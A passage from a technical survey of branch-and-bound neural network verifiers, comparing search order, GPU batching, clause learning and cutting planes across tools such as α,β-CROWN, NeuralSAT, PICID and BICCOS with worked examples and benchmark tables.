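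ABONN gives each unsettled subproblem a score for how likely it is to contain a counterexample:

λ · depth / K + (1 − λ) · bound / lowest bound,

where K is the number of ReLUs in the network and λ was normally 0.5. A subproblem scores higher if it lies deeper in the tree or has a more negative bound. The depth term is tiny in practice. At depth 50 in a network with 4,852 ReLUs, it adds only about 0.005, so the bound decides almost everything. ABONN then descends from the root towards high scores, with a bonus for branches it has explored less, as in the Monte Carlo tree search used by game-playing programs.

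Fukuda and colleagues ran 552 robustness queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each:

| Network | Queries | Breadth-first | ABONN | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 112 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 104 | 59 | 57 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 115 | 27 | 106 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 120 | 23 | 67 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 101 | 26 | 75 | 38 |

The search order made no useful difference on the digit classifiers but a very large difference on the CIFAR-10 networks, which classify small colour photographs. But breadth-first search is a weak baseline. Bunel and colleagues already explored the subproblem with the lowest bound first, which is close to what ABONN does when the depth term is negligible. A verifier that first looks for counterexamples by gradient search might also find many of them before it starts branching.

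As expected, the advantage was clearest on queries with a counterexample. On the two-layer digit classifier, both orders took almost the same time on properties that hold. But on the deep CIFAR-10 network, ABONN was faster on those properties too. Fukuda and colleagues call this surprising and conclude that ABONN visited fewer subproblems, probably because the new order led to better branching choices.

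That explanation conflicts with their description of the branching rule, which picks a ReLU using only the phases already fixed in the subproblem. When the property holds, such a rule builds the same tree whatever the search order. Either the rule in the program also depends on something outside the subproblem, or the time difference has another cause. Counting the subproblems for each order would show which is right, but the published comparison gives only times.

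### Graphics processors and batches

In 2020, Bunel and colleagues identified LP solving as the main bottleneck in branch-and-bound verifiers and suggested that GPUs might compute tight bounds more efficiently. α,β-CROWN, which combines several methods built on CROWN's bound propagation, removed most of the LPs.

The α in α,β-CROWN is the slope of the lower line that bounds an unstable ReLU. In the toy network, s lies between −4 and 4 and a = ReLU(s), so a ≥ αs for any α between 0 and 1. Neurify fixes the slope at one half here, but the best slope depends on the property, so α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent.

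The β refers to multipliers for the conditions that splits add, similar to the ones GCP-CROWN uses for cuts. Suppose the verifier has made a active, so that s ≥ 0, and wants a lower bound on s. For any β ≥ 0, the term βs is not negative, so

s ≥ s − βs = (1 − β)s.

Changing β from 0 to 1 raises the lower bound on the right-hand side over the original box from −4 to 0, so the verifier can use the condition without solving an LP.

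This method suits a graphics processor because all the subproblems of a query share the network's weights. They differ only in their limits, phases, slopes and multipliers, and each needs the same sequence of matrix operations. The verifier can stack the vectors for a thousand subproblems into one matrix and process them as a batch. Simplex is much harder to batch, since every LP needs its own sequence of pivots. Batching is also safe in plain branch-and-bound, because no subproblem depends on another's result.

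α,β-CROWN won the top-score award at VNN-COMP (2021) and also came first in 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools on 16 benchmarks in the main track. Each team chose between machines of equal cost, two types with a graphics processor and one with 64 virtual processors instead. The six highest scores were:

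| Tool | Graphics processor | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | yes | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | yes | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | no | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | yes | 987.2 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | yes | 796.4 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | no | 740.3 | 810 | 786 |

The scores measure speed only indirectly, because a tool received the same points for a correct answer whether it took one second or nearly the whole time limit. The limits were short, though. Tools had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property, while Reluplex had averaged about 9,600 seconds per network on the first of those properties. The totals also depend on how many benchmarks a tool could run, and nnenum entered only 11 of the 16.

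The top two tools used graphics processors, but PyRAT came third without one, ahead of two tools that had one. NNV used its graphics processor only for a method that gives probabilistic guarantees. α,β-CROWN has advantages besides batching, including cuts, clipping and a MILP mode for small networks, so we cannot tell from the competition how much of its lead comes from the hardware.

### Is batching a fourth setting?

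Batching affects speed separately from the three settings, even though developers chose bound propagation as a bounding method partly for its speed on graphics processors. The same verifier can run with a batch of one or a batch of a thousand, using the same relaxation, branching rule and order of preference. On an UNSAT query, both runs would build the same tree but take very different amounts of time. In the formula T = N × t, batching reduces t without changing N.

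None of the experiments above isolated the effect of batching, but some give an idea of its size. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues on small image classifiers, β-CROWN processed about 1,760 subproblems per second on average, and Gurobi about 25. Batching accounts for only part of that seventyfold difference, because Gurobi does more work on each subproblem.

For the ABONN experiment, Fukuda and colleagues list a machine with an eight-core processor and 16 GB of memory, but no graphics processor. α,β-CROWN settled 249 of the 552 queries there, only 19 more than the breadth-first baseline, and it settled 16 fewer on the four-layer digit classifier. It wins competitions by a wide margin, but it lost most of that advantage here. The lack of a graphics processor may be the reason, though the two programs differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

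The three settings therefore explain only part of the differences in speed. They explain much of the variation in the size of the search tree, which largely determines speed when verifiers share the same code and hardware. They explain much less of the difference in speed when one verifier processes subproblems in batches and another solves them one at a time.

Batching also changes which settings work best. The search starts with one subproblem and at most doubles the number at each level, so a batch of 1,024 cannot be full before the tenth level. Until then, a graphics processor has unused capacity, so lookahead near the root probably adds less time for α,β-CROWN than it otherwise would. Search order matters less with large batches, because a verifier that takes every waiting subproblem at once doesn't have to choose which to process first.

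Clause learning is harder to combine with batching. If a verifier bounds a thousand subproblems together, a conflict clause learned from one of them can save work only in later batches, so with larger batches, more of the search runs without the latest clauses. The combination is still practical, since NeuralSAT, the runner-up in 2025, uses both clause learning and a graphics processor.

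## What clause learning adds to a search tree

Batching reduces the time per subproblem but does not change the search tree. Clause learning can shrink the tree, because a contradiction found in one branch can save work in others. Proof theory has exact results on how much smaller this can make a search. Most of them concern logical formulas or integer problems, and applying them to ReLU networks takes an extra argument.

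### Why a conflict clause holds everywhere

A conflict clause for a ReLU query states that certain phases cannot all occur together in a counterexample. If the impossible combination is p1, …, pk, the clause is "not p1, or not p2, …, or not pk". *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* requires that the query logically imply the clause.

To prove that the clause is valid, let R be a relaxation of the whole query, including the condition that the output violates the property, so that every counterexample satisfies R. Suppose an LP solver finds that R has no solution once the verifier adds the conditions for p1 to pk. A counterexample with all k phases would be such a solution, so every counterexample must break at least one of the k conditions, as the clause requires.

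This argument uses none of the other phases the verifier had fixed at the time, so the clause stays valid when those phases change. The clause also holds for any stricter query on the same network, such as the same property on a smaller input box, because adding constraints cannot make an infeasible LP feasible. But R must be valid for the whole query, so if it uses bounds tightened inside a branch, the clause must also include the phases those bounds depend on.

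Shorter clauses exclude more combinations of ReLU phases. With 20 unstable ReLUs there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations. A conflict between three phases leaves the other 17 ReLUs free, so its clause excludes 2^17 = 131,072 combinations, an eighth of the total. A clause that lists all 20 phases excludes only one combination.

The verifier can often shorten the clause without extra computation by leaving out phases whose multiplier in the LP's certificate of infeasibility is zero. According to *Improving Conflict Analysis in MIP Solvers by Pseudo-Boolean Reasoning*, MILP solvers find the reasons for an infeasible LP in this way. Planet's elastic filtering solves further LPs to look for a short list of phases.

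### Pruning, back-jumping, learning and propagation

Planet's example used three ReLUs,

c = ReLU(t), d = ReLU(1 − t), e = ReLU(x1 − x2),

where t is the sum of three inputs, and c and d cannot both be inactive. Suppose a verifier makes c inactive, d inactive and e active, and only then solves an LP. It can use the contradiction in four ways:

| Technique | What the verifier does | Where it saves work |
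|---|---|---|
| Pruning | discards the current subproblem | nowhere else |
| Back-jumping | also skips the untried half in which e is inactive | where c and d are both inactive |
| Learning | records "c is active or d is active" | nowhere yet |
| Propagation | makes d active whenever c is inactive, without a split or an LP | in every branch |

Back-jumping still leaves an ordinary search tree. Since e played no part in the contradiction, one can replace the split on e with its refuted half, which gives a smaller tree. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011) likewise defines DPLL, the basic branching procedure behind SAT solvers, to include fast backtracking and restarts but not learned clauses.

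A plain tree, by contrast, may have to refute the same combination repeatedly. Here the verifier splits on e first:

```
whole query
├── e active
│   ├── c active
│   └── c inactive
│       ├── d active
│       └── d inactive    contradiction
└── e inactive
    ├── c active
    └── c inactive
        ├── d active
        └── d inactive    same contradiction
```

If the other leaves close immediately, this tree has 11 nodes. A verifier that learns "c is active or d is active" in the upper half does not need to split on d in the lower half, so its tree has 9. In the 20-ReLU case, a verifier that splits on the 17 unrelated ReLUs first could refute the same three-phase conflict up to 131,072 times, compared with once if it split on the three ReLUs in the conflict first.

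A better branching rule can therefore replace learning when there is only one conflict. Better bounding can also help. A verifier that recomputes its bounds by LP after each split, as reluBaB does, would find that d is active as soon as it made c inactive.

A clause can save work elsewhere in the same search tree only if the verifier drops some of the phases on the path to the contradiction. Two branches always disagree on the phase at which they separated, so a clause built from every phase on one path already holds on every other branch. In this tree, that clause would be "e is inactive, or c is active, or d is active", which already holds throughout the lower half.

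### Tree-like and general resolution

Resolution combines two clauses by removing a variable that is positive in one and negated in the other. MiniSat could derive "c is active" this way from two clauses about c and e. A resolution proof that a formula is unsatisfiable repeats this step until it reaches the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

Any finished search tree for an unsatisfiable formula contains a resolution proof that it is unsatisfiable. At each leaf, the current assignment violates one of the formula's clauses. Each split combines the clauses from its two branches by resolving them on the split variable, or keeps one of them if it does not mention that variable. Repeating this up the tree gives the empty clause at the root. The proof is called tree-like because each derived clause is used only by the node above it. A clause needed in two places must therefore be derived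 twice, whereas general resolution can derive it once and reuse it.

According to *Extended ASP tableaux and rule redundancy in normal logic programs* (2008), DPLL without learning is polynomially equivalent to tree-like resolution, meaning that either kind of proof can be converted into the other with at most polynomial growth. Kremer, Ábrahám and Ganesh (2021), in *On the proof complexity of MCSAT*, cite the result that idealised clause-learning solvers are polynomially equivalent to general resolution. These solvers are assumed to always make the best choices of splits and restarts, which is a strong assumption.

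Ben-Sasson, Impagliazzo and Wigderson (2004), in *Near optimal separation of tree-like and general resolution*, proved how far apart the two systems can be. They constructed a family of unsatisfiable formulas of size n with general resolution proofs of size O(n), for which every tree-like proof has size at least

exp(Ω(n / log n)).

The bound holds for every tree, so even a perfect branching rule cannot avoid it. The gap is nearly as large as possible, because if the shortest general proof has size S, there is always a tree-like proof of size exp(O(S log log S / log S)).

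### Does the gap survive LP bounds?

A verifier uses LPs to close the leaves of its search tree, and an LP can rule out a combination of phases that violates no single clause. A tree with LPs at its nodes might therefore be much smaller than any tree-like resolution proof.

When a formula is translated into inequalities clause by clause, the LP relaxation is infeasible only at nodes where unit propagation also finds a contradiction. The clause "p or q or not r", for example, becomes p + q + (1 − r) ≥ 1, with each variable relaxed to the range from 0 to 1. If unit propagation finishes at a node without a contradiction, every clause is either satisfied or has at least two open literals, so setting all open variables to 1/2 solves the LP. The trees for Ben-Sasson and colleagues' formulas therefore remain exponentially large.

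A simple network transfers this result to ReLU queries. For each 0/1 variable, take an input x between 0 and 1 and two ReLUs,

v = ReLU(2x − 1), w = ReLU(1 − 2x),

and require v + w ≥ 1 in any counterexample. The network computes v + w = |2x − 1|, so x must be exactly 0 or 1. The triangle relaxation allows v ≤ x and w ≤ 1 − x, so it accepts every x from 0 to 1. Making v active forces x = 1, and making it inactive forces x = 0. Ehlers allows a query to contain any linear conditions on inputs and outputs, so the formula's inequalities can be added directly. Splitting on a phase then has the same effect as splitting on a variable, and each node has in effect the same LP as before.

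On these networks, a verifier that splits on single phases and uses only the triangle relaxation needs an exponentially large tree. A verifier that also learns clauses can obtain each clause of the formula from one infeasible LP and then, if it makes the right choices, follow the short resolution proof. Without clause learning, the tree stays exponentially large even if the verifier recomputes the limits by LP, because a new limit helps here only when fixing some x at 0 or 1 makes the LP infeasible, and a tree can reproduce that step with one extra split.

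The gap therefore exists for ReLU queries, but only for networks built to encode hard formulas. No comparable result is known for networks trained on data, or for verifiers that add general cuts. This worst case may never occur in practice.

### When learning is not enough

Repeated work can also make LP-bounded trees too large to search on much simpler problems. In *Complexity of branch-and-bound and cutting planes in mixed-integer optimization*, Basu, Conforti and colleagues (2020) consider m separate triples of 0/1 variables. No two variables in a triple may both be 1, and the task is to prove that at most m variables can be 1 in total. The LP sets every variable to 1/2, which gives 1.5 per triple. Splitting on one variable lowers its triple's total to 1, but the search has to repeat this for the other triples in every branch.

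Basu and colleagues prove that, for m triples of variables, every tree of single-variable splits has at least 2^(m+1) − 2 nodes below the root. But m cuts are enough, each requiring one triple to sum to at most 1. With 20 triples, that is 20 cuts compared with at least 2,097,150 nodes.

Conflict clauses do not solve this problem efficiently either. There are 3^m assignments with exactly one 1 in each triple. They break none of the pairwise rules, so the solver can exclude them only by learning clauses from infeasible LPs. An LP can show that the total cannot exceed m only if at least one variable in every triple is fixed, because an untouched triple can still contribute 1.5. Fixing a variable leaves at most two of the three choices in its triple, so one learned clause excludes at most 2^m of these assignments. The solver therefore needs at least 1.5^m clauses from LPs, which is more than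 3,300 for 20 triples.

*A Concurrency Problem with Exponential DPLL(T) Proofs* (Hadarean, Horn and King, 2015) uses a similar counting argument for SMT solvers. It shows that if k assignments each contain a separate contradiction, a solver restricted to the inequalities in the original formula must learn at least k clauses. In the paper's example, N threads each add one to a shared counter, and the number of clauses a solver needs to prove that the counter never exceeds N grows factorially.

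### Trees with richer splits

The triples are hard for trees partly because each split concerns a single variable. An even simpler example, due to Jeroslow, is the equation 2(x1 + … + xn) = n, where n is odd and each variable is 0 or 1. It has no solution, but proving this with single-variable splits takes an exponentially large tree. If the search can instead split on whether the sum of the variables is at most (n − 1)/2 or at least (n + 1)/2, both halves are immediately infeasible and the tree has three nodes. Part II of *Complexity of branch-and-bound and cutting planes in mixed-integer optimization* (Basu, Conforti and colleagues, 2020) shows that splits on at most s variables, for s up to about n/2, still require trees whose size grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2s).

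*Stabbing Planes* (2017) studies trees that may split on any inequality with integer coefficients. Fleming, Pitassi and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Power and Limitations of Branch and Cut* that these trees can efficiently simulate cutting-plane proofs, even though such proofs can reuse an inequality as often as needed, while each result in a tree stays in its own branch.

The ReLUs c and d show how a tree can manage without shared memory. Let δc and δd be 1 for active and 0 for inactive. Before splitting on anything else, the search splits on

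δc + δd ≥ 1 or δc + δd ≤ 0.

In the second half both ReLUs are inactive, so one LP closes it. The first half now includes the clause as a constraint, and all later subproblems inherit it. Each step of a general resolution proof can become a split of this kind, with one half closing immediately, so a proof with S steps needs a tree of only about 2S nodes.

The split function in Algorithm 1 may divide a subproblem in any way that covers it, so plain branch-and-bound with general enough splits can match the proof sizes of clause learning. This is a serious defence of the unified view. But the branching rule has to choose the useful clause before the search has found the contradiction behind it, whereas a clause-learning solver discovers the clause during the search. The verifiers that Bunel and colleagues describe also split only on single inputs or single phases.

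Richer splits also have limits. Fleming and colleagues prove exponential lower bounds for stabbing-planes trees whose coefficients are not too large, and *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation* (2023) proves lower bounds for general splits.

### Writing a clause as a cut

The unified view has a more practical reply. MILP solvers already write conflict clauses as linear inequalities, and a verifier can add these to every relaxation, so that learning becomes part of the bounding method. Suppose the ReLUs in a set P cannot all be active while those in a set N are all inactive. At least one of them must then be in the other phase. The term 1 − δ equals 1 when a ReLU in P is inactive, and δ equals 1 when a ReLU in N is active, so

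Σ(1 − δi) over P + Σδj over N ≥ 1.

Rearranging gives

Σδi over P − Σδj over N ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of ReLUs in P. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* uses this inequality in a method called BICCOS.

In some cases the cut is very effective. Take two inputs between −1 and 4 with x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5, and let

f = ReLU(x1), g = ReLU(x2).

Both ReLUs cannot be inactive, so the cut is δf + δg ≥ 1. Suppose the verifier wants an upper bound on f + g − x1 − x2. The triangle relaxation gives 1.5. The big-M encoding contains

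f ≤ x1 + 1 − δf and g ≤ x2 + 1 − δg,

and adding these to the cut gives f + g − x1 − x2 ≤ 1. This is the exact maximum, which occurs at x1 = −1, x2 = 2. The verifier gets it without splitting.

For c and d, the corresponding cut δc + δd ≥ 1 does nothing at first. The sum t ranges from −6 to 6, and at the upper edges of the two triangles

δc = (t + 6)/12 and δd = (6 − t)/12.

These always add up to 1, and lower outputs allow larger values of δ, so every point in the triangle relaxation already satisfies the cut. The cut helps only once the verifier makes c inactive. It then forces δd to 1, as unit propagation would.

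An LP also combines clauses less effectively than a SAT solver. "c is active or e is active" and "c is active or e is inactive" become

δc + δe ≥ 1 and δc − δe ≥ 0.

Adding them gives only δc ≥ 1/2, while resolution gives δc = 1. BICCOS compensates by merging such pairs itself, which is equivalent to a resolution step.

BICCOS also has to shorten its clauses, because a clause that lists every split on a path is useless elsewhere in the same tree. It scores each split by how much it improved the lower bound, drops some low-scoring splits whose multipliers are zero, and recomputes the bound. If the new bound still proves the subproblem, the shorter clause is valid, and BICCOS tries to shorten it again. Before the main search, it grows several shallow trees with different splits, since a clause from one tree can be useful in another even without shortening.

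MILP solvers can instead keep the inequality given by the LP's infeasibility certificate. *A Status Report on Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Nonlinear Programming* (2019) explains that this gives exactly one linear constraint per infeasible LP, which is valid throughout the search tree because it combines constraints that are. Tracing the contradiction through variable bounds can give several conflicts, but these need not be linear.

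### What remains of the unified view

Translating clauses into cuts lets a bound-propagation verifier use them on a graphics processor, with one list of cuts for all its subproblems. But the branches are then no longer independent, so the search order matters even on an UNSAT query. The BICCOS paper recommends breadth-first search because subproblems near the root have few fixed phases and so yield short clauses.

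The middle reading, about a verifier's actual run, still fails under this translation because a subproblem's bound now depends on the current list of cuts. Adding a shared list to Algorithm 1 would make it branch-and-cut with information passing between branches, which is more than Bunel and colleagues describe.

The weak reading still holds, since every UNSAT answer has a tree-shaped proof. If the tree must also be reasonably small, the reading fails for single-phase splits with the triangle relaxation, at least on the artificial networks above. The strong reading, about speed, is still open. Whether clause learning matters on real queries depends on how often their conflicts are short enough to recur in other branches, and on how much time the verifier spends finding them.

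## Measured effects of learning in recent verifiers

The cleanest way to measure the effect of clause learning would be to run the same verifier with learning on and off, keeping its bounds, branching rule and restarts fixed, but published experiments rarely do this. The best evidence comes from four systems that get their clauses in different ways. PICID derives them from infeasibility proofs, NeuralSAT from SAT-style conflict analysis, and BICCOS from the splits that led to a refuted subproblem. An extension of Marabou carries conflicts from one query to the next.

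### Reading a clause off a proof

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that joins Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL. CaDiCaL manages the phases and the clauses, while Marabou checks whether the chosen phases are compatible with the network. When they are not, PICID derives the conflict clause from the proof of incompatibility that Marabou already has.

The proof is a list of multipliers known as a Farkas vector. Marabou stores a query as equations with zero on the right-hand side, plus a lower and an upper limit for every variable. The vector has one multiplier per equation. Multiplying the equations and adding them up gives a single equation,

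c1·x1 + c2·x2 + … + cn·xn = 0.

The left side has its largest possible value when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and each variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit. If even this value is below zero, the equation cannot hold and the query has no solution.

Isac and colleagues illustrate this with three inputs i1, i2 and i3, each between 0 and 1, and the network

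b1 = i1 − i2, b2 = 2·i2 + i3, f1 = ReLU(b1), f2 = ReLU(b2), o = f2 − f1.

A counterexample must have o ≤ −2, but none exists because f1 is at most 1 and f2 is never negative. For each ReLU, Marabou adds a variable for the difference between output and input, a1 = f1 − b1 and a2 = f2 − b2. These differences are never negative, and each is zero when its ReLU is active.

Suppose CaDiCaL makes the first ReLU active, so that a1 ≤ 0. Marabou then finds these multipliers:

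| Multiplier | Equation |
|---|---|
| 1 | i1 − i2 − b1 = 0 |
| −1 | 2·i2 + i3 − b2 = 0 |
| −1 | f2 − f1 − o = 0 |
| −1 | f1 − b1 − a1 = 0 |
| 1 | f2 − b2 − a2 = 0 |

The sum is i1 − 3·i2 − i3 + a1 − a2 + o = 0. PICID now looks up where each limit came from:

| Term | Limit used | Largest value | Origin of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | i1 ≤ 1 | 1 | query |
| −3·i2 | i2 ≥ 0 | 0 | query |
| −i3 | i3 ≥ 0 | 0 | query |
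| a1 | a1 ≤ 0 | 0 | choice of phase |
| −a2 | a2 ≥ 0 | 0 | query |
| o | o ≤ −2 | −2 | query |

The left side is at most −1, which is a contradiction. Only one of the limits depends on a choice, so the clause is "the first ReLU is inactive". Without that choice, a1 could be as large as 2, the left side could reach 1, and there would be no contradiction.

If the first ReLU is inactive, f1 ≤ 0 and the third equation alone gives a contradiction. Multiplied by −1, it becomes −f2 + f1 + o = 0, but the left side is at most −2. The resulting clause, "the first ReLU is active", contradicts the other clause, so the answer is UNSAT.

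This method drops irrelevant choices automatically. If CaDiCaL had made the second ReLU active beforehand, the upper limit of a2 would have fallen to zero. The proof uses only the lower limit of a2, so the clause would still include only the first ReLU.

In larger networks, many limits come neither from the query nor directly from a choice. Marabou derives them during the search and stores a Farkas vector for each. PICID therefore works backwards:

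1. For each limit that a choice of phase has set, it adds the opposite phase to the clause.
2. It lists the derived limits in the proof and removes those that the contradiction does not need.
3. It repeats both steps on the vector behind each remaining limit, using only limits that Marabou derived earlier.

The last condition guarantees that the procedure ends. In the example, Marabou also derives that the second ReLU is always active, but neither proof depends on this, so PICID leaves it out. The clause is not always the shortest possible, because an infeasible LP can have several Farkas vectors and PICID starts from the one that Marabou finds.

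### How much PICID gained

Isac and colleagues used four sets of VNN-COMP queries to compare PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. The speed-ups below are ratios of mean times on the queries that every tested method solved. The parallel version of PICID ran on 16 processor cores.

| Benchmark | Queries | UNSAT solved: Marabou | PICID | PICID, parallel | Speed-up of PICID, UNSAT | Speed-up of PICID, SAT |
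|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 82 | 95 | 110 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| CERSYVE (control) | 20 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| SAFENLP (language) | 1,080 | 202 | 246 | 263 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| MNIST_FC (digits) | 540 | 165 | 209 | 215 | 4.6 | 0.66 |

PICID was faster than Marabou on UNSAT queries in all four sets, but on the digit classifiers it took about 1.5 times as long to find a counterexample, and it found 25 to Marabou's 36. This is not too surprising, since clauses exclude regions that contain no counterexample but do not show where one is.

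The gains look somewhat larger because the baseline is Marabou writing proofs in the shared format, which slows it down by a factor of 1.18 to 1.6 on UNSAT queries. When Marabou uses its own proof format, PICID's speed advantage on these queries falls to a factor of between 1.6 and 3.9, but PICID is still spending time writing the longer proofs.

PICID also changes the branching rule. It combines Marabou's usual score with an activity score like MiniSat's, which favours ReLUs that appear in recent conflicts. CaDiCaL probably restarts the search too, as most modern SAT solvers do. Isac and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so the speed-ups reflect the combined effect of the changes and the learned clauses. Running PICID with Marabou's old branching rule would have separated the effect of the new rule from the rest.

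The parallel version divides a query among workers that do not share clauses. With 16 cores, it was only 1.5 to 2.2 times faster than ordinary PICID on the UNSAT queries that all methods solved, and its proofs took longer to check. Isac and colleagues suspect that the separate proof fragments slow the checking, and they suggest that workers share clauses in future.

On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT proved 135 properties, compared with PICID's 95. The gap of 40 is about three times PICID's gain over the baseline. Isac and colleagues attribute the gap to NeuralSAT's incomplete bounding methods, which PICID avoids because they are hard to turn into detailed proofs. Input splitting could also explain it. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) reports that NeuralSAT splits the input box on small networks such as ACAS Xu. If the version in this comparison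 did so too, learned clauses about phases may have contributed little to its lead.

Learning also makes numerical errors more serious, because a wrong clause can wrongly close subproblems anywhere in the search, whereas a wrong bound in plain branch-and-bound can wrongly close only one. PICID reported UNSAT on one CERSYVE query for which Marabou had found a counterexample. It is unclear whether a faulty clause was involved, but PICID had marked some steps of that proof as unproven, so a user would have known which steps to check.

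### NeuralSAT: clauses or restarts?

NeuralSAT follows the DPLL(T) design but relies mainly on bound propagation for the arithmetic. It picks a phase using filtered smart branching, the usual branching rule in α,β-CROWN, and applies unit propagation to its clauses. An LP solver then checks feasibility and tightens the input limits. Bound propagation bounds the output and finds phases that the current choices imply.

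An example from Duong and colleagues has inputs x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2, and the network

p = ReLU(−0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1), q = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = −p + q − 1.

The property is y ≤ 0. The first bound is y ≤ 1, which is too loose to prove it, so NeuralSAT tries q inactive. The bound becomes y ≤ −1, so this half contains no counterexample, and NeuralSAT records the clause "q is active". Unit propagation then makes q active, bound propagation shows that p must also be active, and the LP has no solution.

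The clause does not reduce the number of subproblems visited in this run. Plain branch-and-bound with recomputed limits would visit the same three, since it would close one half of the split and then process the other.

Restarts are the more distinctive part of NeuralSAT's search. After a fixed number of subproblems or a fixed time, NeuralSAT discards its current choices, keeps the clauses it has learned, and starts again with a different order of splits. To measure the effect, Duong and colleagues generated 60 hard queries about image classifiers, all of true properties, and allowed 30 minutes for each. NeuralSAT could restart at most three times, after 300 subproblems or 50 seconds.

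| Clause learning | Restarts | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 58 |
| on | off | 38 |
| off | on | not tested |
| off | off | not tested |

Both versions of NeuralSAT in this experiment learn clauses, although Duong and colleagues present it as a study of clause learning and restarts. The experiment therefore shows that restarts helped NeuralSAT a great deal, but not how much of that benefit depended on the clauses.

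They argue that restarting without clauses would help little because it would amount to rerunning the verifier with a different random seed. That may be right, but a restart also changes which ReLUs the verifier splits on, and a bad split near the root can greatly increase the running time. If each restart came within 50 seconds, the last attempt still had at least 27 of the 30 minutes left, so a few restarts might have helped even without the clauses. However, restarts reduced the median number of search iterations by 11% and of decisions by 9%, despite the repeated work, which suggests that the clauses did save some effort.

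Learning and restarts may also depend on each other. NeuralSAT combines clauses by resolution, but Duong and colleagues describe no step that removes unnecessary phases when an LP or a bound causes the conflict. A clause that lists every choice on its path is useful only in a different tree, such as the one built after a restart. If many of NeuralSAT's clauses were like this, the version without restarts was close to plain branch-and-bound, and learning contributed to the 20 extra proofs.

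The only clause length that Duong and colleagues report is an average of 16 phases, on their largest network, which has 62,464 ReLUs. They calculate that one such clause can exclude 2^62,448 combinations of phases. That number is so large because the network has so many ReLUs. It is 1 in 65,536 of all combinations, the same share that any verifier excludes when it discards a subproblem with 16 fixed phases. A clause of this length excludes more than the discarded subproblem only if the path to the conflict contained more than 16 choices, and they do not report path lengths.

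They also cite NeuralSAT's lead over Marabou on large networks as evidence for clause learning. But Marabou reported errors on those networks, so the comparison says little about how the two searches would have performed. α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier, are better comparisons because they also use bound propagation and graphics processors. At the time, neither learned clauses:

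| Verifier | 60 hard queries | Properties proved on all five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 60 | 452 |
| NeuralSAT | 58 | 411 |
| MN-BaB | 47 | 367 |

NeuralSAT was then a prototype, not tuned for each benchmark, while α,β-CROWN had been in development for more than four years. In 2023, NeuralSAT's developers still listed neuron stability analysis, which settles ReLU phases before the search, as future work, so it played no part in these results. Second place is impressive for a young tool, but the ranking does not isolate the effect of learning from other differences among the three programs.

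### Cuts from refuted subproblems

BICCOS provides a better-controlled test. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* compares it with β-CROWN inside the same verifier, on the same machine and with the same branching rule. Unlike β-CROWN, the basic version of BICCOS adds cuts from refuted subproblems and shortens them. It also searches breadth-first, but this does not affect the comparison, because β-CROWN's tree for a true property would be the same in any order.

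The table gives the percentage of queries that each version proved, for six of the ten benchmarks:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | Cuts from refuted subproblems | The same, with several trees | Cuts from a MILP solver | Automatic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 49.0 | 54.5 |
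| oval22 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| cifar100 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| tinyimagenet | 67.5 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 67.0 | 70.0 |

The inferred cuts improved results on all ten benchmarks, by 1.5 to 6.6 percentage points. The largest gain, on oval22, comes from only two more queries out of 30. Though modest, these gains are the clearest evidence so far that information from one branch can help in others on trained networks.

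On small networks, the general cuts from CPLEX were often as good as those from BICCOS, or better. On oval22, they proved five more properties than β-CROWN. But CPLEX produced no cuts on cifar100 and tinyimagenet, whose networks have up to 31.6 million parameters. BICCOS still worked there because its cuts come from subproblems the verifier has to bound anyway.

Growing several shallow trees before the main search helped less than the paper's text suggests. It raised the percentage on two benchmarks, lowered it on four and left four unchanged. The automatic version, which can also use cuts from CPLEX, achieved the 54.5% on CNN-B-Adv that the text attributes to the shallow trees.

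The effect on tree size varied even more. On one CIFAR network, the basic version reduced the mean number of subproblems from 63,810 to 18,614, with only 169 cuts on average. On tinyimagenet the mean barely changed, from 907 to 903. On another CIFAR network it rose from 1,566 to 26,609. That rise may be misleading, because the averages appear to cover only the queries each version proved, and BICCOS proved some that β-CROWN could not.

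BICCOS had to extend GCP-CROWN's formula to use these cuts on a graphics processor. Each subproblem fixes a different set of ReLUs, so a binary variable in a cut may already have a value in one subproblem but not in another, and the original formula did not allow for this. With the extended formula, all subproblems can use the same list of cuts, so the list does not have to be rewritten for each one.

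### Conflicts that outlast a query

Many applications require a series of closely related queries about the same network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* extends Marabou to keep conflicts from one query for use in later ones. A conflict remains valid in a second query if that query refines the first, meaning that both concern the same network and the first query includes all of the second's allowed inputs and forbidden outputs.

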